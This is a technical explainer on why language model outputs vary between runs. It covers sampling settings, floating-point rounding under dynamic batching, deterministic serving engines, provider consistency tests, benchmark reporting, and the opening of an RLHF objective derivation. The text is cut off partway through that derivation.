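# Non-determinism in language model outputs, what alignment training can do about it, and what it means for work that must be true

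## How a language model produces text, and where variation enters

A large language model is a program that takes in text and computes how likely each possible next piece of text is. Chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude let people converse with such a model. People who ask one of them the same question twice often get two different answers. Engineers call this non-determinism, meaning that the same request to the same model with the same settings can return different outputs. By contrast, pocket calculators and most software that keeps accounts or converts units return the same output for the same input.

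This variation is harmless, even welcome, in a birthday poem. It becomes a problem when somebody is responsible for the result, as with a contract summary or a table of drug doses. That person usually wants the answer to be both consistent and true. These are separate properties, and much confusion comes from assuming that making answers consistent also makes them true.

### From scores to words

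Language models read and write in tokens, which are chunks of text ranging from a single character to a whole word. *Advanced usage*, OpenAI's guide for developers, splits "ChatGPT is great!" into six tokens: "Chat", "G", "PT", " is", " great" and "!". An English token averages about three quarters of a word, so a 500-token answer has roughly 375 words.

The model writes one token at a time. It takes the whole text so far, including the question, and computes a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. A formula turns the scores into probabilities, the serving software selects one token and appends it to the text, and the process repeats with the longer text. It stops when the software selects a special token that marks the end, or when the answer reaches a length limit. Each token stays in the text once added, and every later score depends on it.

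The formula is the softmax. If token *i* has the score *z<sub>i</sub>* and *T* is the temperature, a setting that sharpens or flattens the probabilities, then

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

The exponential makes every result positive, and dividing by the sum makes the results add up to one. The ratio between two tokens' probabilities depends only on the temperature and the gap between their scores. A token that leads another by one point is *e*, or about 2.7, times as likely at temperature 1. At temperature 0.2, the same lead counts as five points, so the ratio is about 148.

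Suppose a model is continuing the text "The capital of Australia is" and only three tokens are possible, with invented scores of 2, 1 and 0. At temperature 1, the exponentials of these scores are 7.39, 2.72 and 1. Dividing each by their sum, 11.11, gives the probabilities. At temperature 0.2, the scores are first divided by 0.2, giving 10, 5 and 0, and then go through the same steps.

| Token | Score | Probability at temperature 1 | Probability at temperature 0.2 |
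|---|---|---|---|
| Canberra | 2 | 66.5% | 99.3% |
| Sydney | 1 | 24.5% | 0.7% |
| Melbourne | 0 | 9.0% | 0.005% |

Sampling means drawing the next token at random with these probabilities. Two independent draws would differ about 49% of the time at temperature 1 and about 1.3% of the time at 0.2. Greedy decoding skips the draw and always takes the most likely token, here Canberra. Division by zero is undefined, so software treats a temperature of zero as greedy decoding. The scores come from training, and if training had given Sydney the 2 and Canberra the 1, greedy decoding would always return Sydney.

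Greedy decoding also chooses each token without accounting for what can follow it. People often use it to approximate the most likely whole sequence, as *MAUVE Scores for Generative Models* (2022) notes, but it can miss that sequence. Suppose one token has a probability of 60% and its best continuation 30%, while a rival token has 40% and a continuation of 90%. Greedy decoding takes the 60% token and ends with a pair whose joint probability is 18%, while the rival pair has a joint probability of 36%.

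One reason to draw tokens at random is the quality of the prose. *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (2019) compared machine text with human text and found that maximizing likelihood produces text that is too probable, with a less varied vocabulary than people's writing. Unrestricted sampling can instead produce text that is too improbable, because the softmax gives every token some probability, however absurd the token would be in context. Each absurd token is unlikely, but there are so many that sampling sometimes picks one. *On Decoding Strategies for Neural Text Generators* (2022) connects this "unreliable tail" to incoherent and off-topic output.

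*The Curious Case* proposed nucleus sampling as the remedy, which most people now call top-p. It keeps the smallest set of the most likely tokens whose probabilities add up to at least *p*, rescales those probabilities to sum to 1, and draws only from that set. Suppose *p* is 0.9 in the example. At temperature 1, Canberra and Sydney together reach 91%, so Melbourne is excluded and the other two are drawn with probabilities of 73% and 27%. At temperature 0.2, Canberra reaches 90% by itself, so it is the only possible result. No theory determines the right values. *Beyond Tokens* (2026), a survey of decoding methods, describes the choice of temperature as a matter of ad-hoc experiment for each application.

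The randomness comes from a pseudo-random number generator, a deterministic program that starts from a number called the seed. The same seed always produces the same series of draws. If the three probabilities are laid end to end on a line from 0 to 1, Canberra covers 0 to 0.665, Sydney 0.665 to 0.910, and Melbourne the rest. A draw of 0.70 therefore selects Sydney. The same seed will produce 0.70 again and select Sydney again, provided the boundaries have not moved.

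That proviso explains why providers describe the seed differently. Cohere, which sells access to its own models, tells developers that the same seed will produce the same tokens, though model updates may break this. OpenAI promises outputs that are "(mostly)" deterministic. Microsoft, which also offers a seed setting, warns that some variation is still common even when the seed and the reported system configuration are the same. A seed fixes the random draws but not the probabilities. If a draw falls close to the boundary between two tokens, a tiny shift in the scores can change which one is selected.

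Users can no longer set these controls on several of the newest models. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* tells developers to remove temperature and top-p from any request whose reasoning effort is not "none". The company's flagship, GPT-6 Astra, does not offer "none", though the smaller GPT-6 Luna does. Claude 5 Sonnet ignores both settings, according to the *Claude 5 Sonnet Migration Guide* from OpenRouter, a company that relays requests to many providers. The evidence on seeds is weaker. In *Is the seed parameter getting deprecated?*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, a user reports that OpenAI has deprecated the setting in its older interface and left it out of the newer one. Setting the temperature to zero, the standard advice, still works for many models, but developers who build on Astra cannot do it.

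### How small differences grow

Because each token depends on all the earlier ones, two runs that differ at one token seldom converge again. As a rough calculation, if a second run has a 0.1% chance of departing from the first at each token, the chance that the two match for *n* tokens is 0.999<sup>*n*</sup>. The chance that they diverge somewhere is therefore under 10% for 100 tokens, about 39% for 500, and about 86% for 2,000.

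Current models make the long case the normal one, since many of them write out a stretch of reasoning before the answer. With 5,000 tokens of reasoning the same assumption gives a 99% chance of some divergence before the first word of the reply. (Two different chains of reasoning can of course arrive at the same reply.)

The constant 0.1% is a fairly crude simplification. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) measured how far token probabilities shift between runs on different hardware and with different numbers of requests processed together. The shifts were negligible for tokens with a probability near 0 or 1 and significant for those between 0.2 and 0.8. The softmax gives a reason to expect this, because at temperature 1 a small change in one token's score changes its probability by about that amount times *p*(1 − *p*). Raising the score by 0.01 therefore raises a probability of 50% by about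 0.25 percentage points and a probability of 99% by about 0.01 percentage points.

So the risk of divergence is concentrated at a few points in the text where two continuations are both plausible, and it is nearly zero between them. This affects where a reader should expect differences, but it need not change the total risk much. Ten such points with a 5% risk each, and no risk anywhere else, give a 40% chance of divergence, almost the same as 500 tokens at 0.1% each.

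Horace He demonstrates one such fork in *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), published by the AI company Thinking Machines. He sent the request "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to a large open model, Qwen3-235B, 1,000 times at temperature zero. The answers were identical for the first 102 tokens, up to the statement that Feynman was born on May 11, 1918. Then 992 of them continued with "Queens, New York" and 8 with "New York City". Both are correct, since Queens is part of New York City. By 1,000 tokens, there were 80 different texts, and the most common had occurred only 78 times. Random sampling was off, so something else had changed the token scores.

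*Non-Determinism of "Deterministic" LLM Settings* (Atil, Aykent and colleagues, 2024) found the same dependence on length across five models and eight sets of multiple-choice questions, with ten runs each at temperature zero. The longer the outputs were, the less often the runs agreed. The models are now old and the exact percentages have little bearing on current ones, but the arithmetic behind the pattern applies to any system that writes one token after another.

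### Four sources of variation

Suppose an analyst asks an assistant about a company's revenue on Monday and again on Friday, and gets different answers. The difference could have at least four causes.

The software may have drawn different tokens, since it samples them at random by design. When the temperature is well above zero, this is the first explanation to check.

The scores themselves may have differed slightly. Servers process many people's requests together, and the rounding in their arithmetic can depend on how many requests are in the group. Anthropic, which makes Claude, has therefore warned developers that results are not fully deterministic even at a temperature of 0.0.

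The analyst may also have reached a different system on Friday. Providers update models, and *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) points out that they may do so silently behind an unchanged name. As a partial check, OpenAI has offered developers a "system fingerprint" with each answer, which it describes as an identifier for the current combination of model weights, infrastructure and other configuration. Routing can also change which model answers. The name "gpt-5.6" is an alias for a particular model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and Anthropic's *What's new in Claude Opus 5.5* describes an option that retries a declined request on another model. Default settings change too. A request that leaves out the effort setting ran at "high" on Claude Opus 5 and runs at "medium" on Opus 5.5. An assistant that searches the web adds what it finds to the text the model reads, so a news story published on Wednesday changes Friday's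 input. Users often want this, because an answer about current revenue that never changed would eventually be wrong.

Lastly, the analyst may have typed the question a little differently. Even one extra space or line break can change the output, according to *Why am I getting different completions on Playground vs. the API?*, an OpenAI help page for developers. The change gives the model a different sequence of tokens, so its scores differ from the first step on, even though a person would read the question as the same.

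Only deliberate sampling and the numerical differences in serving are non-determinism in the strict sense, because they can change the output while the request, the model and the settings stay the same. Updating the model or rewording the question changes one of those inputs. Papers differ on what they include. *Stochastic CHAOS* counts silent updates among the sources of "system-level nondeterminism", while *Dissecting Non-Determinism in Large Language Models*, by da Silveira, Vega Centeno Olivera and colleagues, lists randomness and sensitivity to wording as separate influences on experimental results.

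One case is borderline even within the strict sense. He observes that a server can be deterministic, always giving the same results for the same full set of requests, while each user still sees variation because no user controls what the others send. The variation a user sees is what matters to somebody relying on an answer.

The narrow definition is useful because different kinds of variation need different remedies. A developer can pin a model version where the provider allows it, store the search results and send the question from a fixed template. These steps are sensible, but they don't affect the random draw or the server's arithmetic. A model update can still change the output when sampling is switched off.

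### Where training comes in

Some people hope to remove the variation through training. After its first training, on a large body of text, a model predicts how text continues. Anthropic notes that such models are not inherently good at answering questions or following instructions. Developers then tune them. In preference tuning, people, or a second model trained on their judgments, compare outputs, and further training makes the higher-rated kind more likely. The main forms are reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) and direct preference optimization (DPO). Preference tuning is a large part of what people mean by alignment training, the effort to make a model behave as its developers and users intend. It changes the model's scores but not the draw or the server's arithmetic, so it is unclear how much of the variation it can remove.

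The other hope is that a steadier model would be more truthful. Hallucination is fluent output that is false or unsupported by the source it is meant to report. Examples include an invented court case and a statement in a summary that happens to be true but appears nowhere in the summarized document. The procedure of scoring, selecting and appending does not check whether the text is true. A false continuation can get a high score if it resembles the training text closely enough, and the resulting sentence reads as smoothly as a true one.

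### Repeatable answers and true answers

Whether an answer repeats and whether it is true can combine in four ways.

| | True | False |
|---|---|---|
| **Repeatable** | An assistant gives 30 as the number of days in April, every time. | An assistant names Sydney as the capital of Australia, every time. |
| **Varying** | Asked how to descale a kettle, an assistant suggests vinegar one day and citric acid the next. Both work. | Asked for the telephone number of a small restaurant, an assistant makes up a new one at each request. |

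"Repeatable" can also refer to either the wording or the content of an output. Atil and colleagues measured both by counting how often ten runs returned exactly the same characters and how often they gave the same multiple-choice answer. Neither measure depended on whether the answer was right. On a set of logic puzzles, GPT-4o gave the same answer in all ten runs for 99.6% of the questions, with a median accuracy of 100%, but the full text matched for only 36.8% of them. Agreement in meaning is usually called consistency, and a program that compared only the raw text would have missed it on most of the puzzles.

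Their figures also contain the opposite case. On 110 questions about public relations, the small model Llama-3-8B chose the same option in all ten runs for 106 questions, but that option was correct for only 68 of them. On the other 38, about a third of the full set, it gave the same wrong answer every time. Asking each question twice would have made the model look reliable on nearly the whole set.

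This variation raises several practical questions. Why do answers still differ when random sampling is off, and what are the trade-offs of preventing this? How much of the variation can preference tuning remove, in principle and in actual training runs? If a model repeats an answer, how strong is that as evidence that the answer is right? Finally, how much human checking do rule-based programs and generated text each need before the results are fit to use? The makers of a rule-based program can often list in advance the ways it can fail, while generated text can be wrong anywhere and in any plausible form.

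## Why identical requests get different answers with random sampling off

Greedy decoding always picks the highest-scoring token, so if two runs of the same request give different answers, the scores must have differed. These scores often differ slightly between runs because of the way computers add numbers.

### Rounding and the order of addition

Computers store most numbers in floating-point form, as a fixed number of significant digits plus an exponent that places the decimal point. A machine that keeps three digits can store 1230 and 23.4, but not their exact sum, 1253.4, which it rounds to 1250. Losing 3.4 hardly matters in itself, but when a machine adds three or more numbers, the amount lost can depend on the order in which it adds them.

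Servers commonly run language models in BF16, a format that uses 16 bits for each number and keeps between two and three decimal digits. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, give the example of adding 0.0016, 0.0027 and 1. Just above 1, the numbers that BF16 can represent are 1/128 apart, or about 0.0078. If the machine adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.0043, which is more than half a step, so adding that to 1 rounds up to 1.0078. If it adds 0.0016 to 1 first, the result rounds down to 1, and so does the result of then adding 0.0027. In FP32, a 32-bit format with about seven decimal digits, the two orders agree on this sum, though not on every sum.

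The number of possible results grows quickly with the number of terms. Thinking Machines took eight numbers that should cancel to exactly zero, added them in 10,000 random orders, and got 102 different totals, all very close to zero. A language model computes its scores through many layers of sums with thousands of terms, so adding those terms in a different order can easily alter the scores slightly. This doesn't yet explain why the order would change when the request, the model and the machine are the same.

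### Why the usual explanation fails

The usual explanation, which Horace He of Thinking Machines disputes, is parallel hardware. A graphics processor (GPU) has many cores working at once, and nobody controls which core finishes first. If the chip adds partial results as they arrive, the order of addition varies from run to run, and so does the rounding. The version of this explanation that he quotes comes from Yuan and colleagues.

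As a counterexample, he multiplied the same two matrices on a GPU 1,000 times in BF16. The results were identical to the last bit, even though the test involved plenty of parallel work and rounding.

Adding results in the order they arrive requires a special instruction called an atomic add. Kernels, the programs that carry out single operations on a GPU, mostly avoid it. Either one core computes a whole sum, or several cores compute fixed parts of it and the kernel combines the parts in a fixed order. The calculation that turns text into scores usually contains no atomic adds, though some calculations used in training do. The server therefore returns exactly the same scores when given exactly the same inputs in the same batch.

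### How other people's traffic changes the arithmetic

Users don't control the batch their request runs in. Servers get much of their speed from dynamic batching, which processes together, in one pass, whichever requests are present. Batch size varies with load, and the kernels divide their work differently for different sizes.

With many rows of numbers to process, each core can take a row and add it up from start to end. With only a few rows, this would leave most cores idle, so a fast kernel splits each long sum across several cores and then adds the partial sums. In matrix multiplication, this is called split-K. Regrouping the additions changes the rounding. Very small batches can also lead a kernel to use different hardware instructions, each with its own internal order of addition.

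Thinking Machines demonstrates the effect by multiplying one row by a matrix, first alone and then as the first of 2,048 rows. The two results for that row should match because the other rows don't enter into its calculation, but the largest difference between them was 1,669.25. The inputs ranged from −1,000 to 1,000, so large positive and negative products nearly cancelled, which made the rounding error stand out. The shifts in a real model's scores are far smaller. Rerunning the script on the same hardware and software produces the same discrepancy, so a test that only repeats one calculation misses it.

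Attention is the operation that relates each token to the earlier ones. The server stores intermediate results for earlier tokens in the KV cache so that it doesn't have to recompute them. The order of addition in attention can then depend on how much of the text is already cached and how the server has split up a long prompt, as well as on the number of requests in the batch.

Other users' requests affect how the arithmetic for a request is grouped, but none of their text leaks into it. Models served from CPUs or Google's TPU chips depend on load in the same way as those served from GPUs.

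### From a rounding difference to a different text

Most of these differences don't change the output, because greedy decoding depends only on which token has the highest score. The output can change when the top two tokens have nearly equal scores, since a small difference can then reverse their order.

Yuan and colleagues give an example in which two runs of the same question produced identical text up to one word. For that next word, the model gave "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91% in the first run, but "have" 46.65% and "know" 46.64% in the second. Greedy decoding therefore chose "know" in the first run and "have" in the second, and each run then continued from a different text.

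*LLM-42* (Gond, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) compared Llama-3.1-8B's outputs for 350 requests run one at a time with its outputs for the same requests run in ordinary batches at six requests a second. Each output was 512 tokens long. The two versions often agreed for hundreds of tokens, but after the first mismatch, the next matching stretch was close to zero tokens long for most requests.

The same chain explains why 1,000 greedy completions in the Feynman test produced 80 different texts. When Thinking Machines replaced the kernels with batch-invariant ones, which add numbers in the same order whatever the batch, all 1,000 completions were identical. Thread timing seems unlikely to explain that result. Both continuations were true at the point where the completions first diverged, so the new kernels only made the choice between two correct sentences consistent.

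### Repeat runs on older and newer models

When Atil and colleagues ran their ten repeats at temperature zero in 2024, researchers could still only guess at the mechanism. Accuracy in the best run exceeded accuracy in the worst by up to 15 percentage points, and individual answers varied even more. On 100 college mathematics questions, GPT-4o got 88 right in at least one run but only 44 right in all ten, though nothing had changed between runs.

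The researchers suspected that the optimizations that make hosted models fast were causing the variation, so they ran Llama-3-8B on their own GPUs without them. The outputs stopped varying. A fine-tuned GPT-3.5 also varied less, which they thought was because its requests weren't processed alongside other customers' requests. The local run fits the batch-size explanation well, but it removed batching, prompt slicing and outside traffic together, so it doesn't show which of them mattered.

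Yuan and colleagues ran four open models with greedy decoding on twelve set-ups, which combined two types of GPU, either two or four GPUs, and batches of 8, 16 or 32 requests. One of the models was DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a small model that writes out long reasoning before it answers. In BF16, its accuracy on AIME'24, a set of 30 competition mathematics problems, had a standard deviation of 9.15 percentage points across the set-ups. The length of its answers to the same problem also varied, with an average standard deviation of about 9,200 tokens. In FP32, the standard deviation in accuracy was zero.

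The nine-point swing amounts to fewer than three problems, because AIME'24 has only 30 problems, each worth 3.3 points. On MATH500, a much larger set, the same model's deviation was 1.04 points. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a model of similar size without long reasoning, varied by 1.71 points on AIME'24. The large swings therefore occur when a model that reasons at length is tested on a small set of problems, and many reasoning models are scored on such tests.

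Their thread-based explanation fits poorly with their own experiment, because the results changed when they varied batch size and hardware. They were also surprised to find that smaller batches made token probabilities more variable. This may be because some kernels switch to split sums when there are few rows, though neither team tested this.

A more recent experiment isolates the effect of batching. Suzuki (2026), in *Making every stage of medical device document assessment with large language models*, asked models whether public documents about blood glucose meters met specific regulatory requirements. Each answer included a label ("Satisfied", "Not satisfied" or "Cannot determine"), a reason and quoted evidence. He served Gemma 4 31B, an open model, on one GPU and sent it 70 prompts, five times each, from eight simultaneous senders. With batch invariance on, all 350 outputs matched those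 from a run that handled one request at a time. With batch invariance off and everything else the same, the output varied on 58 of the 70 prompts, and on 5 of those the label changed.

An older open model, Qwen3-32B, behaved the same way. Suzuki works for a company that sells a deterministic pipeline for this kind of work, so outside replication would be useful. But the on-and-off comparison is simple, and anyone with the same chip can repeat it.

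### Repairs and what they cost

The crudest fix is to process each request alone, so that the batch size is always one. This is impractical for a busy service because most of its throughput comes from batching.

Another approach makes the rounding errors smaller. If the server computes in FP32, the order of addition still varies, but the probabilities shift so little that the most likely token rarely changes. Yuan and colleagues found that only 2.2% of MATH500 answers from the small reasoning model diverged across set-ups in FP32, against more than 90% in BF16. But FP32 doubles memory use and running time. Their compromise, LayerCast, stores the model's weights in 16 bits and expands each one to 32 just before use. It needs 34% less memory than full FP32 and kept divergence below 3.4%. Some divergence remains because the probabilities of the top two tokens can be arbitrarily close.

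Batch-invariant kernels fix the order of additions but leave the rounding as coarse as before. For matrix multiplication, they use a single configuration for every batch size, even sizes it suits poorly. For attention, Thinking Machines fixed the size of the pieces into which cached entries are split, rather than the number of pieces. A conventional kernel might split 1,000 entries into four pieces of 250, then use a different number of pieces when the server's load changes. The invariant kernel always cuts after every 256th entry, giving three pieces of 256 and one of 232, so the boundaries stay the same at any load.

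The first test used an 8-billion-parameter model on one GPU to generate 1,000 answers of about 100 tokens each. The ordinary server finished in 26 seconds. The first deterministic version took 55 seconds, and a better attention kernel reduced that to 42, about 60% longer than the default. Two widely used open-source serving programs, vLLM and SGLang, have since added deterministic modes. In Suzuki's comparison, vLLM's mode lengthened the run by 18%, but it could not serve one of the three models he tried. The feature is still in beta.

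SGLang's version also makes random sampling reproducible. It derives the random noise for each draw from the seed by a fixed formula, and it keeps the token probabilities the same between runs, which a seed alone does not do. The same input and seed therefore always select the same token. A developer can get varied answers by changing the seed and reproduce any one of them by reusing its seed.

#### Checking afterwards instead

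Gond and colleagues, mostly at Microsoft Research, think batch invariance is a stricter condition than determinism requires. They object that it slows computation. On their hardware, the standard matrix-multiplication kernel reached 527 trillion operations a second, while the batch-invariant kernel from Thinking Machines reached 194 trillion, a loss of 63%. (Thinking Machines had measured a loss of about 20% in its own test.) Gond and colleagues also object that somebody has to write and maintain a second set of kernels.

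Their third objection is that one customer who needs a repeatable answer slows down everybody else, because all the requests in a batch pass through the same kernels. With eleven ordinary requests in progress, SGLang produced 931 tokens a second. When one of the eleven required determinism, the whole batch had to switch to deterministic mode, and output fell to 415 tokens a second. On larger jobs, where every request ran in deterministic mode, output fell by between 24% and 36%.

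LLM-42 works by writing first and checking later:

1. The server generates a run of tokens in the ordinary fast way, in whatever batch happens to be present.
2. It then feeds those tokens back through the same model in a block of fixed size. Since the shape of the calculation is always the same, so is the order of addition, and this second pass gives the same result on every occasion.
3. If the fast tokens match the second pass, the server releases them to the user. At the first mismatch it keeps the second pass's token, throws away everything after it and resumes from there.

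The server also overwrites the KV cache with the values from the checking pass. Otherwise, tiny discrepancies from the fast pass would remain in the cache and could later change which of two nearly tied tokens the model picks, even though every token so far had matched.

Checking tokens is faster than generating them because the server can check a whole block at once but must generate tokens one at a time. Small blocks use the hardware poorly, but a mismatch near the start of a large block forces the server to redo more tokens. The server had to redo 6.8% of tokens with blocks of 32 and 46% with blocks of 256. Gond and colleagues therefore check small blocks from several requests together.

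In the eleven-request test, LLM-42 generated 911 tokens a second when one request required determinism, within 3% of the ordinary speed. When every request required it, LLM-42 was still faster than SGLang's deterministic mode in all but one workload, where it was 6% slower. More than half of the requests needed no correction. These figures come from a single 8-billion-parameter model on one type of GPU, and the SGLang release is now about a year old, so the size of the advantage may well have changed. The argument about which requests determinism slows down doesn't depend on the exact numbers.

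#### Gaps in the deterministic modes

Fixing the kernels so that batch size doesn't affect their results may not be enough, because the server also slices prompts and reuses cached results. *Vosti* (Qin, Du and colleagues, 2026) defines a guarantee that the whole system should meet. For a fixed model and deployment, two requests with the same prompt and the same starting state of the random number generator must receive scores identical to the last bit at every position that both outputs reach, regardless of how the server groups, slices or caches the work.

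vLLM and SGLang were tested against this standard. vLLM's batch-invariant mode passed all 784 comparisons with Llama 3.1 8B, but every deterministic configuration of both programs failed some comparisons with Gemma 3 4B. In one vLLM configuration, the score for a token processed as part of a prompt matched the score for the same token when generated in only 5 of 384 cases. The likely cause of several failures is a setting inside the attention kernel that depends on the longest text in the batch.

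A mismatch in the bits often has no visible effect, because the highest-scoring token usually stays the same. But Suzuki saw outputs change when he reduced the amount of prompt text that vLLM processes in one step from 16,600 tokens to 4,096, with batch invariance on. Nothing changed when the server handled one request at a time. With eight at a time, over a hundred of 776 outputs differed from the reference run, as did six or eight of the labels.

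Qin and colleagues' own engine, also called Vosti, passed all 5,488 of their comparisons across seven models. They also give a machine-checked proof that scheduling and cache reuse never alter the inputs to a calculation, and that the kernels perform the same operations in the same order on those inputs. The proof assumes that the compiler and the chip work correctly. Vosti generates text 1.36 to 3.19 times as fast as vLLM's batch-invariant modes, but more slowly than SGLang's deterministic mode or either program's default mode. So far it runs only on a single GPU. Qin and colleagues acknowledge that the guarantee is limited, since an engine that gave every token a score of zero would also satisfy the definition.

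None of these engines is guaranteed to give the same output on different hardware. When Suzuki moved his pipeline from one NVIDIA GPU model to another, 34 of 776 labels changed. Eleven days later, a second machine with the new GPU model reproduced the first one's results exactly. Being able to regenerate a record in ten years therefore depends on the GPU model as well as the software.

AI companies have their own reason to want determinism, because rounding differences can disrupt reinforcement learning. One program generates answers and another uses them to adjust the model. Rounding differences between the two mean that the model is trained on slightly different probabilities from those used to generate the answers. In an experiment by Thinking Machines, training without a correction for this mismatch collapsed partway through, but it ran smoothly when the two programs' probabilities matched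 bit for bit. DeepSeek has built batch-invariant kernels into the training software for its V4 model, according to Qin and colleagues.

### What hosted models offer now

Customers of a hosted model can't apply any of these fixes themselves. They can only change the settings the provider offers, and providers are removing these settings from their newest models.

Some providers no longer accept a temperature of zero for certain models. GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6 Luna, Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Haiku 5.5 all rejected it when Suzuki left reasoning at its default. *Measuring and Improving Behavioral Consistency in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that gpt-5-mini, OpenAI's smaller GPT-5 model, accepted nothing below 1.0 early in 2026.

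Other providers accept the setting but ignore it. Google's documentation lists temperature, top-p and top-k as deprecated and ignored from Gemini 3.6 Flash onward. DeepSeek's documentation for its reasoning model states that setting the temperature causes no error and has no effect. *Wrong and More Confident* (2026) quotes this warning and confirmed it by sending a problem to DeepSeek's R1 twice at temperature zero. Both runs gave the same correct answer, but the derivations differed. Silent acceptance is arguably worse than refusal, because a developer who set the temperature to zero years ago may never learn that it stopped working.

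The setting still works on Claude Haiku 4.5 and on many open models that answer without long reasoning, including Gemma 4 and Mistral Medium 3.5. Anthropic's interface does not accept a seed. Providers that do accept one usually promise only "best effort" reproducibility, so the same request with the same seed may still return different text.

Suzuki tested how consistent the answers customers receive are by sending each of 70 of his prompts five times in one day to each of fourteen deployments. A deployment is a particular model reached through a particular company's service. He requested temperature zero and a fixed seed wherever the service accepted them. The table gives the number of prompts, out of 70, on which at least one of the five runs differed.

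| Model and service | Temperature zero | Label differed | Cited passages differed | Any character differed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI | Rejected | 6 | 11 | 70 |
| GPT-6 Luna, OpenAI | Rejected | 14 | 20 | 70 |
| Claude Opus 5.5, Anthropic | Rejected | 11 | 23 | 70 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, Anthropic | Accepted | 4 | 11 | 31 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, Amazon Bedrock | Accepted | 0 | 1 | 2 |
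| Gemini 3.8 Flash, Google (Gemini API) | Ignored | 0 | 0 | 14 |

Most of the rows are weak evidence about rounding. A model that rejects temperature zero draws its tokens at random, so its variation mixes deliberate sampling with whatever the server's arithmetic adds, and nobody outside the company can separate the two. Only Claude Haiku 4.5 ran with sampling off and no reasoning. It still gave different labels on four prompts through Anthropic's service, but hardly varied through Amazon's. The model and settings were the same, so the difference probably comes from how the model was served.

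The Gemini row shows that answers can be stable even without a temperature control. They looked less stable across days, as the chance that two outputs differed rose from between 1% and 9% within a day to between 18% and 52% from one day to the next. A label or two also changed, although the model name stayed the same.

The column for cited passages may matter most to someone who relies on the answers. Claude Opus 5.5 changed its label on 11 prompts and its cited passages on 23. One requirement was that a study should include at least two meters and ten measurements per glucose level. The model judged this requirement met in one run and not met in another, citing a different study from the same document each time. In the other three runs, it could not determine the answer.

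With reasoning turned down, seven of the eight deployments that allowed it changed their labels on more prompts than before. GPT-6 Luna went from 14 prompts to 42. This is consistent with the rule that longer outputs diverge more, because that rule concerns the whole text, not just the label. A model that reasons through a problem can reach the same conclusion in different ways, while one that answers at once may be closer to choosing at random on the hard items.

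Earlier hosted models with a working temperature control varied too. In *Quantifying non deterministic drift in large language models* (2026), gpt-4o-mini returned a different output about a quarter of the time at temperature zero, and Llama 3.1 8B less than a tenth of the time. Anyone who needs the same text every time currently has to run an open model with one of the deterministic engines on hardware they control, and accept any resulting difference in quality.

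### Reporting benchmark scores

Benchmark tables commonly give one score per model, often from a single run at temperature zero, on the assumption that a second run would give the same score. The figures from Yuan and colleagues show how wrong that assumption can be. If two laboratories each tested the small reasoning model once on AIME'24, on set-ups that varied as those in the study did, the difference between their scores would have a standard deviation of √2 times 9.15, or about 13 percentage points. A ten-point gap between the laboratories would be unremarkable, and so would an apparent ten-point gain from a new training method that had no effect. On MATH500 the same calculation gives about 1.5 points, which is still larger than some of the gains papers report.

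They advise sampling at a temperature above zero, running the test many times, and publishing the average score with error bars and the mean answer length. For the same model in BF16, averaging 64 runs per score instead of 16 reduced the standard deviation between set-ups from 1.7 points to 0.4. In FP32 it fell only from 1.2 to 0.7, so these estimates are rough. Researchers who can do only one greedy run should do it in FP32.

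Atil and colleagues recommend publishing the highest and lowest scores, because in the cases they examined the scores did not follow the bell curve that a standard deviation suggests. But this range can only widen as runs accumulate, so a model tested three times will tend to look steadier than one tested thirty times. A range reported without the number of runs is therefore nearly meaningless.

A deterministic engine produces exactly the same score on every run, so a developer who changes one line of code and sees the score move knows that the change caused it. But that score is still only one of those the model could have earned, because equally valid arithmetic on a different chip would resolve some near-ties between candidate tokens differently. Publishing the score without error bars hides this variation. Reporting it honestly means varying the seed or the hardware on purpose and including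 the spread.

The number of repeat runs needed depends on how rare a change they must detect. If each run has a 45% chance of departing from the usual answer, five runs will still all agree about 5% of the time, so five matching runs rule out only gross instability with 95% confidence. Ruling out a 5% chance with the same confidence takes 59 matching runs, and a 1% chance takes 299. The runs should also be spread over more than one day, since Gemini 3.8 Flash changed its labels only between days.

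## What the mathematics says preference tuning can and cannot remove

In principle, preference tuning could make one answer so likely that random sampling almost never picks another. How close training can come to this depends on the objective it maximizes. The standard objective has an exact solution that can be derived in a few lines.

### The objective

In RLHF, the second model that learns from people's comparisons is called the reward model, and it gives each answer a number called the reward. Developers usually assume that people's choices follow the Bradley–Terry model, in which the chance that a person prefers one answer to another depends only on the difference between the rewards:

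$$P(y_1 \text{ preferred to } y_2) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r(y_1)-r(y_2))}}$$

Equal rewards give an even split. A lead of one point means that about 73% of people prefer the higher-rated answer.

Training then adjusts the language model to make the following quantity as large as possible:

$$J(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[r(x,y)\big]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big)$$

In this formula *x* is the request and *y* is a whole answer, rather than a single token. The model in training gives the answer *y* with probability π(*y*|*x*). The reference model, which is the model as it stood before preference tuning, gives it with probability π<sub>ref</sub>(*y*|*x*). The first term is the average reward of the answers the model would draw. KL stands for the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the tuned model has moved from the reference model:

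$$\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big)=\sum_y \pi(y|x)\,\log\frac{\pi(y|x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y|x)}$$

The divergence is zero if the two models give every answer the same probability, and positive otherwise. The developers choose β, a positive number that sets the penalty per unit of divergence. *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) gives the usual range as 0.01 to 0.1.

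*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023), the paper that introduced DPO, describes two purposes for the penalty. It is meant to keep the tuned model near text resembling the reward model's training data, because the reward model is accurate only for such text. It is also meant to keep the tuned model from collapsing onto single high-reward answers.

### The best possible model

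For one request, the symbol *x* can be left out. Since *r* equals β log *e*<sup>*r*/β</sup>, the reward and the penalty fit under a single logarithm:

$$J(\pi)=-\beta\sum_y \pi(y)\,\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}}$$

The terms in the denominator do not add up to one over all answers. Calling their sum *Z* and dividing each by it gives a proper set of probabilities:

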